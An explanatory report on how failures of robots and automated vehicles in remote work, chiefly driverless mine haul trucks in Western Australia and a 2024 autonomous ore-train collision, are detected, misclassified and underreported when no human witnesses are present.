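# Using AI and Robots First Where Few People Are Present: How Failures Are Seen, Reported and Tested

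## Why machines go first where people are few, and what witnesses contribute

People often use robots, remote-controlled vehicles and automatic sensors for dangerous, remote or unpleasant work before bringing them into ordinary workplaces. These machines haul ore through desert mines, enter wrecked reactors, travel under ice shelves, and monitor pipelines and fishing decks. Some use AI models trained on data, many run on conventional programming, and quite a few are steered remotely by a person. The usual reason for starting in such places is that a failure there will probably not hurt anyone. But this also means nobody is there to see the failure, and much of what investigators learn about accidents comes from people who were present.

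Roboticists often call this kind of work "dull, dirty, and dangerous". Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*. Only 80 mentioned a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer, and only 25 formally defined any of the three words. The phrase mostly serves as a justification that everyone already accepts, though it is still a pretty good one.

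### The case for starting where people are absent

*Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* (2026), a study of Brazilian injury records, gives a worldwide figure of 2.93 million work-related deaths in 2019, of which 11.3%, or about 330,000, came from injuries. If a machine works under an unstable roof in place of a person, that person cannot be killed when the roof falls. This benefit does not depend on the machine being good at the job. Fewer sailors would drown even if crewless ships sank as often as crewed ones.

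*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele et al., 2026), a literature review for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, concludes that robots make work considerably safer physically by preventing traumatic injuries and sparing workers hazardous conditions and repetitive strain. Refuse collection is one example. Nakajima and colleagues report that refuse collectors in the United States suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, and the federal institute for workplace safety recommends trucks with a mechanical arm that lifts the bins. With these trucks, the driver stays in the cab and nobody has to step into traffic.

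Mistakes also do less harm where few people are present. New machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and a failure that would only break the machine in an empty tunnel could injure a child on a busy street. Waiting for a perfect machine also does harm, because people keep getting hurt doing the job in the meantime. Official figures probably understate the potential benefit. Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, and they suggest that robots may have more to offer where underreporting is likely.

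### The worry about evidence

A company that has run its machines for years in a desert will reasonably cite those years when it wants to run them near a town. Aviation has a similar problem with software, and *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines when past operation can count as evidence for approving software in a new role. Under the aviation standard it interprets, a period of operation counts only if the software ran in a known environment and someone recorded its successive failures, so hours without failure reports are weak evidence unless the reporting worked.

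The handbook lists ways in which problems go unreported. Users keep problems to themselves, or find a workaround and stop mentioning them, and vendors may not ask for repeat reports of the same problem. Ferrell and Ferrell also urge caution when the history comes from a role in which failure mattered less than it will in the new one, which is the case when a machine moves from the desert to a town.

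Even a complete record of how a machine performed in one setting may not be a good guide to how it will perform in another. The Ariane 5 rocket reused alignment software from Ariane 4, which had suited the older rocket's launch sequence. Ariane 5 flew differently, the software produced an error, and the rocket destroyed itself. Better failure reports from Ariane 4 might not have helped, because the conditions had changed.

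In *Accident analysis will show how safe autonomous shipping really is*, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List applies a similar caution to crewless vessels, saying it is too early to link "autonomous" with "safe" until investigators have a track record and some incidents to study. Neither source argues for keeping people in dangerous jobs so that they can observe accidents. Coldicutt and colleagues accept the measurable safety gains but add that new harms often come with them, sometimes as errors that are "difficult to replicate or discern".

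The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because one is talking about harm to people and the other about how many failures anybody learns about. Harm depends on how often a machine fails and who is nearby when it does. Moving people away certainly reduces it, so an injury count of zero at a site with no people is almost no evidence about the machine. Whether people still learn about the failures depends on what replaces the people who were moved away.

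### Remote control and autonomy

The word "unmanned" covers very different arrangements. In remote operation, a person controls the machine from a distance through cameras and instruments. In autonomous operation, the machine chooses its own movements within limits that people set. A controller is a person in a control room who supervises one or more machines of either kind. A witness is a person near enough to perceive a failure directly and able to report it.

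Controllers are not witnesses, because they depend on telemetry, the measurements a machine sends to people elsewhere while it works. If the camera faces the wrong way, they can't see what happened. Many machines also carry a recorder, which stores the machine's sensor readings, decisions and actions for later inspection, but it helps only if somebody recovers it and has a reason to look.

In practice, the line between remote and autonomous operation is blurry. In May 2026 the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, announced the first global code for autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, a ship counts as autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention. But *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, from the ship-certification company DNV, explains that the code also applies to single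 functions, so one ship could steer itself across open water and then be docked by a person ashore. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore, calls it unclear whether a remote operations centre needs a human operator at all. On the roads, Nakajima and colleagues note that technicians were remotely helping "driverless" cars out of trouble while few people outside the companies knew it.

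### What a person on the spot does

The best numbers on what witnesses contribute come from conventional cargo ships. Stig Eriksen, an engineer at the University of Southern Denmark, obtained one shipping company's reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and described the results in the trade magazine Hansa (2021). International rules require shipping companies to report near misses internally, but outsiders hardly ever see the reports. Eriksen found 481 near misses that could have become marine accidents, and asked how each would have turned out on a ship in open sea that had no crew but could call a shore control centre for help.

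People on board had discovered 87% of the incidents. Eriksen judged that a crewless ship would have had a worse chance of stopping the incident in almost half of the cases involving fire or flooding, but would have done just as well in nearly all of the navigation cases. Only 8% of the navigation cases happened in open sea, the only part of the voyage where Eriksen's scenario removed the crew.

The 87% comes from near-miss reports, which leave out incidents that neither the crew nor the alarms detected. The reports also come from one company, whose ships had crews, and builders have less reason to fit a sensor for every leak when an engineer walks past the pipe. Eriksen expects crewless ships to be designed differently. He also attributed 38% of the near misses to human error. The conference paper with the full analysis, *On board human operators*, still calls human presence vital for detecting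 and stopping incidents.

Noticing is probably the hardest of a witness's contributions to replace, because so much of it is unplanned. An engineer can smell hot oil while doing something else, but a sensor measures only what somebody thought to measure.

Witnesses also intervene by closing a valve or using an extinguisher, which is presumably why fire and flooding look so bad in Eriksen's results. A controller can do some of this from a distance if the builder has fitted the right equipment and the controller knows the job. Norwegian captains and mates doubt that this knowledge will last. In a study covered by Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), they worried about losing their skills and relying too heavily on the technology, as well as about the ships' technical safety.

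Witnesses also call for help, including for strangers. In *At least as safe as manned shipping?*, Porathe, Hoem and colleagues tell a fictional story in which a traffic operator sees an overturned kayak in a tanker's path and radios the crew, who slow down and turn. Nothing on the tanker had broken, so a system that monitored only the tanker's own faults would not have reported the kayak.

Witnesses can also contradict an official account. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) cites a survey of 98 employees at several industrial facilities. More than 85% had a work-related illness or injury, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. The company records made the facilities look safer than they were, and the researchers could discover this only because there were employees to ask.

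Finally, people remember context that nobody designed an instrument to capture. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that a carmaker may quickly learn from telemetry that an air bag went off but still not know the road conditions, whether everyone wore a seat belt, or whether anyone was hurt.

Human witnesses, however, do not report everything. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers, depending on the study, had not reported their own injuries or illnesses to management or to the compensation system. Some feared the consequences, while others found the paperwork too much trouble or saw the injury as part of the job. People might be more willing to report a machine that went wrong but hurt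 nobody, or they might not bother.

### From failure to statistic

Azaroff and colleagues explain such losses with a model that Australian researchers developed, in which every step toward an official record is a filter. A worker has to realise that an injury happened, connect it to the job, decide that reporting is worth the risk, and tell a supervisor. The supervisor has to believe the worker and write it in the log. Then the government's annual survey has to sample that log. Some cases drop out at each step, so the injuries that remain "will be fewer and more severe", as the Australian researchers put it.

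A shorter version works for machine failures:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance of being classed as a safety matter × chance of being reported

Each chance applies only to the failures that got through the step before, so the chances can be multiplied. Detection probability is the chance that, when a failure happens, a person notices it or an instrument registers it. The last two steps depend heavily on the reporting threshold, which is the minimum harm or damage, or the type of event, for which a rule requires a report. They also depend on who does the reporting. Often it is a self-report, an incident report made by the organisation that runs or built the machine.

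The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose a fleet of trucks has 100 failures per million hours, first with drivers and then without.

| Invented case | True failures | Detected | Classed as safety | Reported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drivers | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65 |
| Without drivers, less noticed | 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Without drivers, machines log everything | 100 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 85 |
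| The same logging, safer machines | 80 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 68 |

Recorded failures fall by 57% between the first row and the second, although the trucks fail exactly as often as before. An analyst who assumed that failures were still as likely to be recorded would work backwards from 28 and wrongly conclude that the true rate had dropped to 43.

In this example, the fall in classification lowers the count more than the fall in detection does. If only detection had fallen, to 0.7, the record would show 50 failures. If only classification had fallen, to 0.5, it would show 36. Incidents are easily misclassified without anybody lying. A driver frightened by a truck's violent braking will say so, but when the cab is empty, the same event can look like a production delay, and some incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia were recorded under the wrong heading. People can also misclassify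 incidents on purpose. Azaroff and colleagues describe a plastics plant where a manager counted an injury only if it led to hospital, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments.

A pattern like the one in the second row may have occurred across the United States, where recorded rates of workplace injury and illness fell by around a quarter between 1992 and 1998. In *Wounding the Messenger*, Azaroff, Lax and colleagues (2004) argue that part of this fall came from workers becoming less able to report, as insecure jobs spread and more employers rewarded low injury counts. Their strongest evidence is that deaths from injuries at work fell by only 9% over the same years. An earlier analysis by Conway and Svenson had credited real safety improvements, because workplace audits found no more underreporting in 1996 than in 1987. Azaroff and colleagues reply that those audits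 only checked company reports against other company documents, so they would have missed any injury absent from both. They don't claim that underreporting explains the whole fall, and the evidence doesn't establish how much it explains.

The argument uses deaths as evidence because they are hard to overlook, so researchers can check less reliable figures against them. Researchers can't make this check at a site without people.

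### When machines notice more

The third row of the table is as plausible as the second. Drivers get tired, look the other way and forget, while a machine can log its speed, braking and position every second of every shift. A fleet that does so may catch small failures that no driver would have mentioned. In the invented example, the record gets worse by almost a third even though the trucks have not changed. In the fourth row, the trucks are a fifth safer, but the record still looks slightly worse than it did with drivers.

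Road vehicles already show the effect. NHTSA requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and those involving driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. The regulator warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them. Fully automated vehicles tend to record crashes well, but many cars with driver assistance do not, and their makers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the published counts alone.

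The direction of the bias in a given fleet should be measured, because companies partly choose how much they detect. One way is to plant faults, which means introducing failures on purpose, under safe conditions, to see whether monitoring notices them. Better telemetry makes a company's own record look worse, so companies are rewarded for not looking. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants the rule to say that a manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its vehicles has a duty to find such crashes itself.

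## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australian mines

Mining companies in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks for more than ten years, mainly to carry iron ore and waste rock in the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region in the north of the state. Haul trucks are dangerous to work in or near. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) cites official figures of five fatal haul truck incidents in the state between 2000 and 2012. Haulage also suits automation because the trucks repeat the same routes on roads that the mine controls.

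Western Australian mines now run large fleets of driverless trucks. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara are autonomous, and BHP runs 41 at its South Flank mine, according to *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026), a feature in the trade magazine MINE. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025, and by November 2026 they had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a University of Queensland review, cites a 2022 count of 1,070 autonomous trucks worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. The people who made that count expected more than 1,800 worldwide by the end of 2025.

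### How the trucks find their way

These trucks operate autonomously, although a controller can override them remotely, for example to make one tip its load. Before a truck can drive, surveyors must measure the ground and staff must build a virtual model of the mine with its lanes, loading areas and dumps. The control system gives each truck an assignment and a lane, then grants it exclusive permission to use a section of road. Other trucks have to wait until that section is free. Manned vehicles in the area carry a screen that shows where the trucks are and which sections they have permission to use.

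Each truck also scans for obstacles with radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. If the truck loses its wireless connection, it stops immediately. One controller supervises about 25 trucks. Pascoe and colleagues call the technology artificial intelligence, but nearly everything they describe is a map, a permission or a fixed rule.

All this works only if the virtual mine matches the real one. A truck may reverse into a pile of dirt that nobody has surveyed. At the time of the study, the trucks could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider, so they could brake hard for either. They also could not recognise a wet road. A human driver slows down in the rain and warns other drivers, but a driverless truck depended on its traction control and on somebody adding a low-speed zone to the map. Safety stops could also cause trouble, because a truck that braked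 suddenly often left its lane, especially in the wet.

### Incidents filed as "financial"

The most detailed public evidence on how these trucks fail comes from one mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as BHP's Jimblebar. Pascoe and colleagues (*World Safety Journal*, 2022) studied the mine's records from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when it was replacing manual trucks with driverless ones. They read 1,223 incident reports and kept the 998 that involved a truck, 566 with manual trucks and 432 with driverless ones. They sorted these incidents by type and underlying hazard.

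The researchers had heard about certain truck incidents that they couldn't find in the mine's database. They had searched for incidents with a health or safety impact, but staff had recorded a "significant portion" of the driverless incidents as having a "financial" impact instead. When the researchers included that category, they found more truck incidents.

A driverless truck that slides off the road has lost control just as it would have with a driver inside, although the empty cab can make "financial" seem like the right label for the incident. The next time it happens, a light vehicle may be beside the truck. Pascoe and colleagues also argue that a system that breaks down when nobody is there can presumably do so when people are present.

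The researchers don't give the share of incidents that staff filed this way. If it was a third, a search for safety incidents would have shown about 577 driverless incidents per million hours, while the full record showed 866. The researchers noticed that incidents were missing only because they already knew of some that should have appeared. An outsider running the same search would have had no reason to suspect this.

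### What changed when the drivers left

The table shows the main results. The hours are the number of incidents divided by the published rates, and the last row is based on those hours.

| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Truck incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Implied hours driven | about 585,000 | about 499,000 |
| Incidents in which someone was injured | 136 | 3 |
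| Most common type | Driver injury (136) | Lane breach (190) |
| Second most common type | Another machine hit the truck (135) | Possible collision detected (135) |
| Incidents per million hours, leaving out injuries | about 735 | about 860 |

Driver injuries were the largest category for manual trucks. They were mostly to the back, neck and shoulders, caused by heavy loading, rough roads and long hours in the seat. Driverless trucks largely eliminate these injuries, which is probably the best argument for using them. The three injuries in the driverless operation involved people who were refuelling, testing or repairing a truck. One technician reached into a lidar unit that looked as if it had stopped but was still spinning.

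When injuries are excluded from both records, however, the driverless trucks have the higher incident rate. Some of the driverless total must reflect better detection, because the two fleets recorded different kinds of event, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the driverless trucks were driven worse. Of the 432 driverless incidents, 190 were lane breaches, in which a truck drifted outside its assigned path. A human driver has no assigned path and probably wouldn't report drifting half a metre to the left. The manual record has only 20 truck slides. The 135 detections of a possible collision include events in which nothing touched, and two human drivers who passed a bit too close might not have reported it.

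Other failures may have become harder to notice. Excavators at the mine still had human operators, who sometimes dropped rock too hard into a truck or hit it with the bucket. Pascoe and colleagues link 107 manual incidents to this hazard but only 27 driverless ones, a fall from about 183 to 54 per million hours. Perhaps the driverless trucks parked more precisely under the bucket. But a driver feels a bad load and may report a sore back afterwards, while there is nobody in an empty cab to complain, so a bad load goes unreported unless the damage shows. The study can't separate these explanations.

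The hazards changed as well. Drivers' lack of awareness caused 140 manual incidents, more than any other hazard. For the driverless trucks, the most common hazard was the condition of the road, with 116 incidents against 32 for manual trucks. Another 38 came from losing the network, a kind of failure the mine had not had before.

### Rates that do not reconcile

According to Pascoe and colleagues, the site's yearly rate of truck incidents fell by 91% between 2014 and 2018. The rates for the five years were 589.1, 857.9, 723.6, 540.0 and 51.0 per million hours. Almost all of the fall came in the last year, as the 2017 rate was only 8% below its 2014 level.

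The yearly and overall rates are also inconsistent. The researchers give a rate of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any of the five years. That is impossible if both come from the same data, because an overall rate is an average of the yearly rates, with busier years counting for more. A final-year rate of 51 is also hard to reconcile with the driverless trucks' average of 866, since they did a growing share of the driving. The researchers must have used different hours or incident counts for the two sets of figures, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

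So neither the 91% nor the gap between 968 and 866 is a reliable measure of what automation achieved. Even if the underlying hours are correct, chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in twelve. Pascoe and colleagues warn against treating these rates as an absolute measure of how safe the trucks are.

The counts are more reliable. The categories add up to the stated totals, and no plausible error in the hours could explain the difference between 136 injuries and three. The shift from injured drivers to trucks outside their lanes is surely real, and so is the misfiling. But the study covered one mine using one product, the researchers had to interpret brief descriptions, and they accept that staff may not have reported every incident. It also examined early versions of the technology, which manufacturers have had years to improve.

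### What reached the regulator

Outsiders mostly learn about such incidents from the state's mine safety regulator (the Department of Mines and Petroleum in 2015, DMIRS by 2021, and now WorkSafe WA). It publishes short summaries of selected incidents so that other mines can learn from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 that involved autonomous haul trucks, from January 2010 to May 2021. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 incidents involving driverless trucks in five years. Part of the difference is expected, because the law doesn't require a report on every event, but the public still sees only a tiny part of the record.

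In the largest group in the review, 18 incidents, a manned vehicle entered the path that a driverless truck had permission to use, causing the truck to brake. The two collided in seven of these incidents. Because such incidents always involve a person, they are probably more likely than others to be reported to the regulator, so the 18 do not establish that a third of all driverless failures involve manned vehicles.

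Incidents repeatedly involved the screens in manned vehicles that show the trucks' positions and intended paths. One driver couldn't see a truck's intended path on the screen, zoomed out to look for it, and then saw headlights turning toward the vehicle. Another was so busy with the screen, which was between the front seats, that the vehicle ended up about four metres from a truck. A water cart driver, partly blinded by a lighting tower at night, checked the map and misread the truck's position. The mines had provided the screens because the trucks had no driver who could wave or use the radio, but the screens also took some of the attention of people working nearby.

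Ten more summaries describe trucks that lost their grip on wet roads. One truck rotated about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. An engineering analysis of another found that the truck had "operated as designed". It had braked hard while sliding, as programmed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that this was the best response. In two other cases, a truck hit another driverless truck after rain. Nobody was at risk in those collisions, but the trucks would have slid the same way if the other vehicle had been manned.

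### A silent driver and a misplaced boundary

Two incidents from 2018 show how differently failures can be discovered. In January, a driverless truck was turning right at an intersection when a light vehicle coming from the opposite direction failed to give way. The truck detected the risk and stopped, but the light vehicle carried on and passed less than ten metres in front of it. The driver neither made an emergency call nor told a supervisor. Replays of the recorded movements revealed the incident.

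Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They suspect that the driver went ahead on purpose, trusting the truck to stop. If so, the only witness had a good reason to say nothing, and without the recording the mine would never have learned that people were starting to rely on the trucks' brakes, a habit that could kill someone on a wet road.

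The other incident, in May, involved an autonomous drilling rig, which bores holes for explosives. Somebody had entered the wrong boundary when updating the rig's working area so that it could move to a new spot. The rig drove past a line of cones into an area where a manned drill was operating. Workers nearby saw it coming up behind the manned drill and called the control room, and the controller stopped it about 15 metres away.

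A replay would have been much less useful here. The rig was inside the permitted area recorded in the control system, so no alarm went off. The cones marked the real boundary, but they were not in the software, so somebody had to look at the ground. Recorded data can be more reliable than the account of a person who has something to hide, but it is a poor way to check the map the system uses.

### The water cart and the moving trucks

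The map was also the problem in a collision at Jimblebar during a night shift in August 2014. The trade magazine PACE Today thought it might be the first serious collision involving an autonomous vehicle on a mine. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes the sequence of events.

A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted them on the ground or told other drivers what they were for. The driver of an oncoming water cart, which wets the roads to keep dust down, didn't know the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart in its path, but it was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver tried to swerve, but the vehicles collided.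 The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

The cart had a screen that showed the truck's planned path, but the regulator lists the driver's lack of awareness only as a contributing cause, alongside the mine's poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. A driver looking through the windscreen could not tell that there was an intersection. The truck's log would presumably have shown that it followed its assigned path and then braked for an obstacle. To find out why the obstacle was there, investigators needed to know what the road looked like and what the driver had understood. Pascoe and colleagues report that after the collision, suppliers enabled the trucks to predict where nearby vehicles were heading and slow down earlier.

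DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes the second case, from December 2019, in which a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff misunderstood why the trucks were standing still. They assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't move again by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive them away by hand. They also gave instructions to switch off the equipment in other nearby vehicles.

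But the trucks, which were still connected, had stopped because the vehicles around them had lost their connection. The control system had put a protective zone, called a safety bubble, around each of those vehicles. When somebody deactivated the last vehicle, the final bubble disappeared and nothing was blocking the trucks, so they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator was getting into a cab and managed to take control. The other jumped clear as the second truck went past.

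Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that no component malfunctioned after the trailer failed. The trucks had lights showing which mode they were in, but the operators hadn't looked at them. The regulator suggests that earlier network problems had made people less wary. The sensors did not detect a person about to climb aboard. If nobody had been standing there, the same events would have looked like a successful recovery from a network fault, and there would have been nothing to report.

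Similar incidents have happened at other mines when a connection returned. In February 2019, a driverless truck owned by the iron ore company Fortescue stopped during a reported wi-fi outage and later reversed into a parked truck. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of communications error must have occurred. Mining Monthly reports that an excavator operator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland left the cab during an outage and was on the way back when the network returned. A driverless truck started reversing and hit the excavator before the operator could move its boom out of the way.

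### One controller, about 25 trucks

Without drivers, the controller is the person most likely to hear about a problem, and controllers are busy. One told Todd Pascoe, for the doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), that a manned mine had 40 drivers who could think for themselves, whereas one controller now looked after 25 trucks on average, with one colleague to plan their work. The controller said of the job, "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". At the Jimblebar rate of 866 incidents per million hours, 25 trucks running for a 12-hour shift would have about one recorded incident every four shifts, which the controller would handle on top of routine requests.

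Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite Chirgwin's research in several control rooms. Controllers commonly worked for up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went the entire shift, because there was often nobody to replace them. Every controller Chirgwin interviewed had to write reports by hand about the shift's events, although the software had already stored much of this information. A controller this short of time will probably report the incidents that stopped production and leave out those that were merely odd.

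Controllers also have little direct knowledge of the mine. They can't see that a road has become slippery, so they rely on workers in the field to tell them. Companies used to put the control rooms at the mines but are increasingly moving them to distant operations centres, which makes it harder for controllers to know the conditions on site. Reports from the workers who remain at the mine, including grader drivers, are therefore very important.

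Controllers and technicians can also override a truck because they have misunderstood the situation. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the tasks that automation had left to people. One was clearing detected objects, which means telling a stopped truck that it can go on. This is usually harmless, because trucks stop for all sorts of rubbish. At Jimblebar, though, trucks stopped after correctly detecting earth banks that nobody had surveyed, then reversed over the banks after someone cleared the objects. The person who cleared them was looking at the map on the technician's display, where there could appear to be nothing in the way.

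### The evidence that the mines became safer

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues devote much of their review to failures but conclude that the risk of collision is markedly lower with driverless trucks. BHP has reported that safety at Jimblebar kept improving after the years Pascoe and colleagues studied. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many collision near misses at its driverless sites as at its manned ones.

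A lack of witnesses can't easily explain a difference that large, especially as the driverless trucks' own logs should make near misses easier to find. But the figure comes from a company presentation, and the reviewers don't explain how Rio Tinto counted near misses at either kind of site. If its staff filed some of them under "financial", as happened at Jimblebar, the real difference would be smaller.

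Fortescue's evidence is weaker. After its 2019 collision, the company said its driverless trucks had "safely travelled" more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, as the trade site Mining.com reported in *Not so autonomous*. Judging the trucks' safety from that distance would also require a count of what went wrong.

The most convincing evidence is more specific and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the hours. Manual trucks at Jimblebar had 74 incidents in which one vehicle failed to give way to another. Among the driverless trucks, Pascoe and colleagues found that breaches of the priority rules between haul trucks had fallen to zero. This is because two driverless trucks can't both have permission for the same piece of road.

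Human drivers also cause many accidents. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who drove into a controlled area at night without following the entry procedure, because they had seen one truck leave and assumed it was safe. A loaded manned truck hit their vehicle on a ramp, and the vehicle got caught on the truck's emergency ladder. In 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and a tyre exploded. No driver was in the cab to be hurt, and a worker nearby happened to see it.

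Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The regulator now publishes monthly summaries, and WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) says that mines report vehicle incidents "too frequently". It groups the lessons under light vehicles, haulage vehicles and road trains, mobile plant, and site traffic management, with no heading for driverless trucks. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary June 2026 edition* (2026) begins with a 16-tonne gearbox that fell off a machine and started a small fire, which a worker put out with a hose. Such accounts are useful to other mines, but they don't show how often driverless trucks fail. To show that, the regulator would have to publish separate incident counts for driverless and manned trucks, along with the hours each type had driven. In June 2026 it was still "working towards" an interactive statistics page,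 according to WorkSafe WA's *MAPAC Communique 17 June 2026* (2026).

### What regulators ask of the mines

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, is the state's main guidance. It isn't law, but a court can use it to judge what a mine should have known and done. Under the code, the companies that build the system should tell the mine about any remaining risks. The mine should train everyone on site, including people who never touch the trucks, and should record, report and investigate incidents together with the builder and the department. An appendix gives examples of incidents specific to autonomous machines and explains how to report them, which makes it harder for a mine to claim it didn't know they were reportable.

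The code also recommends separating driverless trucks from manned vehicles wherever possible. In New South Wales, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists separation among the five collision controls that inspectors check. The other four are mine layout, collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems and safe isolation of machines. Seven of the 53 Western Australian summaries describe a manned vehicle colliding with a driverless truck, and separation would have prevented all seven. But better separation would also have moved away the workers who stopped the drilling rig. A mine that follows the advice therefore needs another way to find a wrong boundary, such as sending a surveyor to check the ground before a machine is allowed onto it.

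The code's gaps matter more now than they did in 2015. It doesn't apply to remote operations centres, where more and more of the controllers work. It also excludes machines that run on rails, so it doesn't cover driverless ore trains. The state's newer code, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, covers road design, traffic plans and vehicle maintenance, but its published scope doesn't mention autonomous trucks.

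## The driverless ore train collision of May 2024

Many of the Rio Tinto trains that carry iron ore from the Pilbara mines to the coast have no driver. At about 12:23 am on 13 May 2024, one of them ran into the back of 222 loaded wagons standing on the line about 80 kilometres from Karratha. The company said nobody had been in the vicinity, but the union that represents its drivers said six people had been working at the other end of the wagons.

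### How AutoHaul trains run

AutoHaul drives these trains autonomously, working the throttle and brakes. The signalling system limits how far each train may go, and controllers in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south, supervise the traffic. AutoHaul is conventional automation that follows programmed rules, not an AI model that learned to drive from data.

Rio Tinto still needs drivers, who go out to trains that have broken down and can take over in the cab. So there are more people at the track when a train breaks down than when everything is working.

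### The night of 12 to 13 May

Almost all the public detail about that night comes from the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), which appeared four days after the collision and gives the workers' account. The times and movements below come from the union.

At 8:05 pm on Sunday 12 May, a loaded driverless train with three locomotives and 240 wagons came apart behind its 18th wagon while travelling north through the Chichester Ranges. The union says AutoHaul had applied too much power as the train went over a crest. When a long train crosses a crest, its front runs downhill while its rear is still climbing, which strains the couplings. The union says trains regularly separate there.

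Rio Tinto sent crews from two depots, 7 Mile and Emu Hub, and another driver set out from the port of Cape Lambert with three relief locomotives. The 7 Mile driver took the front part of the broken train to a siding, and the Cape Lambert driver drove it from there to the port. The 7 Mile driver stayed with the relief locomotives, which waited near Emu Hub for permission to approach the 222 wagons still on the line. Meanwhile, the Emu Hub crew had gone to the northern end of those wagons to help with the coupling.

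At about 12:10 am, the Emu crew heard a mayday call over the radio warning of a "potential collision". Two of the six workers were aboard the disabled train, and the other four were standing within metres of it. The two aboard climbed off. The crew thought the warning might be about the relief locomotives they were expecting. About 13 minutes later, a second loaded driverless train came up from the south and hit the far end of the wagons. Its three locomotives and a number of wagons derailed.

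Those 13 minutes are hard to explain. Even at 40 kilometres an hour, a train covers more than eight kilometres in that time, which should be enough to stop a loaded one. The union gives both times as approximate, so they may be wrong. Otherwise, somebody recognised the danger early and either could not stop the train or did not know which train to stop. The union doesn't say who made the call. The train's log and the control room's records could presumably show which explanation is right, but neither is public.

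### An override for a train with a driver

Signalling normally keeps a train out of a section of track that another train occupies. A recovery locomotive has to enter an occupied section, and Rio Tinto's procedure for this was called the "On-Site" override. The Mining and Energy Union says the company had introduced it recently, after a collision at Marandoo, elsewhere on its network.

The union believes that controllers meant to send the override to the relief locomotives but sent it to the driverless train in the south. As the union describes the procedure, a supervisor must check and approve the controller's command. A driver in the cab then has 30 seconds to respond before the brakes come on automatically. The driver must also talk to the lead shunter, who is in charge of the coupling, and stop short of a protected zone. Because the later steps depend on a driver, the supervisor's check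 is the only one that remains when the cab is empty.

If the union is right that the override was never meant for trains in autonomous mode, the software could have blocked it on those trains. It is not publicly known whether Rio Tinto has since added such a block.

The workers at the track could not see the commands the control room was sending, so this explanation is an inference. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cites a newspaper report that Rio Tinto suspended the override during the investigation, which fits the explanation. The union calls the suspension tacit confirmation, but a cautious company might suspend any procedure in use nearby when two trains collided.

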